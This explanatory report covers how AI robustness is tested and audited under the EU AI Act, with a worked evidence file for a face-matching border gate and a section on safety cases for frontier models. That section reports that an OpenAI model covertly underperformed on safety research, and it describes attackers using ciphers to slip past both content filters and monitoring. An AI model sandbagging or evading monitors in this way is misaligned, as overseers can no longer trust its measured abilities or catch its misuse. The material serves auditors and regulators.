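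The international ISO/IEC 24029 series also deals with robustness, but only for neural networks. Part 1 is an overview that sorts methods into three types. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls, formal methods prove that a property holds, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 1 describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. Part 2 covers formal methods. As of November 2025, Part 2 was not yet a European standard, and Part 3, on adversarial robustness and shifted data, was still in preparation.

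### Why one pass mark can't fit every system

Before anyone can set a pass mark, they have to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A video filter for children should block harmful videos even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop might accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector as long as it catches most thieves. A limit on the overall error rate would count false alarms and missed detections equally.

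Even two similar systems can need different tests. The paper compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attacks, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well the network separated sick patients from healthy ones, before and after the attacks or the switch to American images.

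If a standard limited the fall in that measure to, say, five percentage points, whether the kidney network passed would depend on the strength of the attack, and whether the X-ray network passed would depend on how different the new hospital was. A pass mark therefore means little unless the standard also specifies the test, and a test designed for one system may be irrelevant to the other. The choice of test must also be justified. *Lost in Vagueness* treats deliberate manipulation as a plausible risk for the tissue slides and differences between populations as the main risk for the X-rays, but someone who could profit from altering a slide could probably also profit from altering an X-ray.

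The paper proposes several layers of standards. General ones would set shared principles and terms, while standards for particular fields would list the relevant risks and the changes to test. A regularly updated repository would list recommended methods, benchmarks and sandboxes (test environments supervised by public authorities). Providers could suggest new methods and share their experience. The proposal fits the Commission's request that standards bodies offer at least a range of technical options where a standard can't cover every use.

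The obvious objection is that providers will then choose their own criteria. A provider usually knows roughly how well its system performs and can set the required score just below that. It could also pick whichever approved test its system does best on, or propose a method that favours its product. *Lost in Vagueness* itself warns of arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. The official checklist for assessing harmonised standards also requires their mandatory parts to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

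This objection justifies setting some common requirements, but not one pass mark for all AI. Automated border gates do much the same job at every airport, so a standard could specify a collection of morphs to test them with and the highest acceptable success rate for those morphs. Without such a standard, a reviewer can ask for a reason for the pass mark that doesn't depend on the system's own results, such as the harm done by one failure or the error rate of the process the system replaces. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise recommend that standards bodies set common rules for supporting a claim, rather than one test or threshold, and require providers to justify their choices.

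Providers that breach their obligations under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### From a test to an audit

A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. Auditors have to determine whether that behaviour, together with records, logs and other documents, supports a claim of robustness. In a review published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues extracted 43 requirements for such an audit from 74 academic papers, which they had selected from 2,890 search results.

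An audit should state what it leaves out and why, who chose and paid the auditor, and how missing information limits its conclusion. It should check whether the test data contain errors and whether they represent the people who will use the system. It should also check how improving robustness affected accuracy, fairness and cost. It should not treat the use of a defence as evidence that the defence works.

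The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 71% agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from outside suppliers and has not been rated.

This level of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because few people would object to checking data for errors, and the researchers acknowledge that such worthy statements may attract favourable answers. Nearly all the requirements scored well, so the ratings do little to help an auditor who can carry out only ten of the 44 checks decide which to choose. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the research but had no role in it, according to the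 researchers.

Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing their conclusions. If auditors given the same requirements and evidence still disagreed about whether a system passed, and couldn't explain why, the requirements would be of limited use to a regulator.

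*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, published in December 2025, starts from the law instead. It breaks the Act's obligations into 11 groups and matches each with ways to check compliance. Some are controls, such as a documented procedure, and others are tests of how the system behaves. The group for technical robustness has seven methods:

| What the reviewer checks | Method |
|---|---|
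| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing, drift detection, deliberate faults, backup components |
| Resistance to attack | Red teaming |
| Safe failure | Handing control to a person |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Whether the model's confidence matches its performance |

The reviewer therefore has only one method for attacks, which is to examine whether someone conducted adversarial testing. The instruction doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or what result is good enough. The researchers applied the mapping to software meant to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network, which the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing. An intruder who knew about this software would try to evade it. A reviewer who asked only whether there had been red teaming would get the same "yes" whether the software had caught 99% of the attacks or 9%.

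The mapping is stronger on technical documentation, where it calls for robustness evidence that a reader can trace to the system's requirements, risks and purpose. It is intended as a reference to build on rather than a complete list. On its own, the robustness table would make a good list of questions for a first meeting with a provider.

### A worked evidence file for a border gate

One example is an automated gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo. The Act probably doesn't class this one-to-one check as high-risk, but a border agency could still require an evidence file in its contract. All the figures in this example are invented.

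The gate has a face matcher and a separate morph detector. It sends anyone it rejects to an officer. The separate detector is useful because a matcher strict enough to stop nearly all morphs may also reject many genuine travellers, as Apila found with a small model.

The table lists the parts of the file, with an objection that a reviewer might raise to each.

| Part | What the provider states | Why a reviewer might reject it |
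|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gate software 4.2, at a fixed threshold, opens for at most 2% of people using someone else's morphed passport. It rejects at most 5% of genuine travellers in normal light and 10% in low sun | The airport runs version 4.3, or its staff can change the threshold |
| Threat model | Two similar-looking people share a genuine passport. They can use any morphing tool but can't practise on this matcher, and they get one attempt | The same matcher is available in a bank's phone app |
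| Attacks | Morphs of 600 pairs of people, made with five tools, then printed and scanned; 60 more by experts who practised on a copy of the gate | The 600 pairs reuse the same 50 faces |
| Stress tests | 2,000 genuine travellers in normal light and 500 in low sun | Hardly any of them have a passport photo more than five years old |
| Budget | 3,000 morphs made by program; two experts for ten days each | A smuggling network could spend months on a method that it can reuse |
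| Acceptance criterion | The whole 95% confidence interval must lie below the limit. The 2% limit is a fifth of the rate at which officers missed morphs in the agency's own trial | The officers saw different morphs, or the provider set the limit after seeing results |
| Results | The four results in the next table, with every image and decision on file | The provider left out an earlier, less successful test |
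| Untested conditions | Masks, heavy make-up, identical twins and tampering with the passport chip | The sales brochure promises protection against "all presentation attacks" |
| Re-test triggers | A new model, camera or threshold; a newly published morphing method; 12 months since the last test | Nobody has the job of looking out for new methods |

For morphs made with software, a pair counts as a success for the attacker if any of its five morphs opens the gate for the second person. This rule is a little harsh on the provider, because real attackers would have to guess which tool works best.

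| Test | Failures | 95% confidence interval | Limit | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphs made by program | 4 of 600 pairs (0.7%) | 0.2% to 1.7% | 2% | Yes |
| Morphs made by experts | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 1.0% to 13.9% | 2% | No |
| Genuine travellers, normal light | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | 2.2% to 3.7% | 5% | Yes |
| Genuine travellers, low sun | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 5.9% to 11.0% | 10% | No |

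The low-sun test failed because it included too few travellers to rule out a true rate above 10%, even though the measured rate was 8.2%. If the measured rate stayed the same, a test with about 1,200 travellers would meet the criterion. The provider should set the new number of travellers in advance, because someone who keeps adding travellers until the result looks good will eventually pass by luck.

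More testing probably wouldn't bring the rate for expert morphs under the limit, because the measured rate is more than twice that. The provider might argue that this test doesn't count, since the threat model assumes that attackers can't practise on the matcher. If the same matcher is in a bank's phone app, the reviewer should reject that assumption. The provider can then either improve the gate and repeat the test with new morphs, or claim only that the gate resists attackers who haven't practised. If it makes the narrower claim, the agency can decide whether the gate is still worth buying.

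A strict criterion can also reject a good gate. With 600 pairs, the provider passes only if five or fewer attacks succeed. A gate that truly let through 1% of morphs, half the limit, would fail slightly more than half the time. The provider should calculate this risk before choosing the sample size, and can reduce it by testing more pairs.

The confidence intervals account only for chance in which people were sampled. If 600 pairs reuse 50 faces, the intervals are too narrow, because one person with an unusually common face can affect dozens of results. The intervals also don't cover the possibility that smugglers choose better lookalikes than the testers did, or that the morphing tools were badly set up. Attack software can be unreliable, as the earlier comparison of libraries showed, so the file should include a trial of the same tools on a public face matcher with known weaknesses.

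Every part of the file also has to refer to the same version of the product. If the morph results come from version 4.1 and the results for genuine travellers from version 4.2, no single version of the gate has passed both tests. Both tests also have to use the same threshold. Otherwise, the provider could use a strict threshold to reject morphs and a loose one to let travellers through quickly.

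Owotogbe and colleagues recommend repeating an assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including newly discovered attacks and changes to the defences. One of their practitioners cautioned against repeating it after every minor change. For the gate, a short regression suite could run after each software update, followed by the full assessment if the results changed noticeably. The provider would have to define "noticeably" in the file, since otherwise it could dismiss any change as too small to matter.

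### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should need similar documentation to continue their largest training runs.

The structure resembles that of the gate's evidence file. A main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence and assumptions. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model won't noticeably help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support this with three smaller claims: filters stop almost all dangerous requests, monitoring catches most users who get past the filters, and nobody can steal the model and run it without either protection. The evidence might be a jailbreak test, a trial of the monitoring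 system and a security review.

Even when each smaller claim is well supported, the assumptions connecting them may not be. Suppose the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through unnoticed. But if attackers write in a cipher that neither the filters nor the monitoring can decode, the same requests may get past both, and the figure could be as high as one in 100. Testing each protection separately wouldn't reveal this, so a reviewer should ask for tests that attack both together.

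A developer may also argue that a model isn't capable enough to help an attacker, in which case jailbreaks matter much less. This argument depends on a capability test, so the reviewer has to consider whether the test measured the model's full ability. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI found that one of its models covertly underperformed on some safety research.

Setting an acceptance criterion is harder for a frontier model than for a gate. Testers can recruit hundreds of lookalikes to test the gate, but they can't observe a representative sample of people who want to build a biological weapon. A single success could also be catastrophic, so a limit such as 2% makes little sense. The developer has to combine measured results, such as the hours experts need to find a jailbreak, with judgements about how many people would try and what else they would need. A safety case should mark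 these judgements clearly, since a reader might otherwise give them the same weight as the measurements.

Developers write their own safety cases, and a developer that wants to release a model will look for arguments in favour. A weak assumption can be easy to miss in a long, orderly document. The regulator or board that reads the case could therefore pay someone else to write the strongest case against release, and give them enough time and access to run their own attacks.

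### What the auditor can see

An auditor can't check evidence that the provider keeps secret. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the provider built and deployed the system, such as code, data, documents and internal test results.

Each kind of access reveals different problems. An auditor with black-box access to the border gate could make new morphs and check the provider's success rate. She would want white-box access to a classifier that seems to resist gradient attacks, to find out whether its gradients are misleading. She would need the training records to find out whether the developer trained a model on the same attacks later used to test it, because neither queries nor parameters would reliably reveal this.

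Internal records also matter because a provider can repeat a test until it passes. Suppose a gate has only a 20% chance of passing a test. If the provider runs the test five times with new samples, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

An auditor who saw only the successful run would think the evidence was strong. To prevent this, the provider could give the auditor the test plan before testing and record every run in a log that the provider can't edit.

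Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Parameters are valuable and someone could steal them, test data may contain personal information, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help criminals. Sometimes the auditor can work on the provider's premises with a copy of the system and take away only her results. Where that isn't possible, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that the audit policy state what the auditor can't inspect, what she may examine instead, how long she has access, and how the restrictions limit her conclusion.

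If the gate's matcher comes from another company, even the provider may have neither its parameters nor a list of its training data, and the supplier may be able to change it remotely. Owotogbe and colleagues' 44th requirement addresses this. The auditor should identify such components, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state what she couldn't check. An inventory of the software, models and datasets in the product would help her find them. It wouldn't show how well the matcher resists morphs, so she would still have to test the complete gate.

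Access also doesn't make an auditor independent. The provider may have chosen her, be paying her and decide whether to hire her again. Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to disclose these relationships and any earlier work on the system. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 76% agreed that audits should include an independent review, and 20% were neutral. An internal auditor may know the system better and find faults sooner, so a provider could use one during development and an outsider before release. The outsider should receive the internal auditor's full list of findings, including those the provider considers fixed, and retry some of the attacks.
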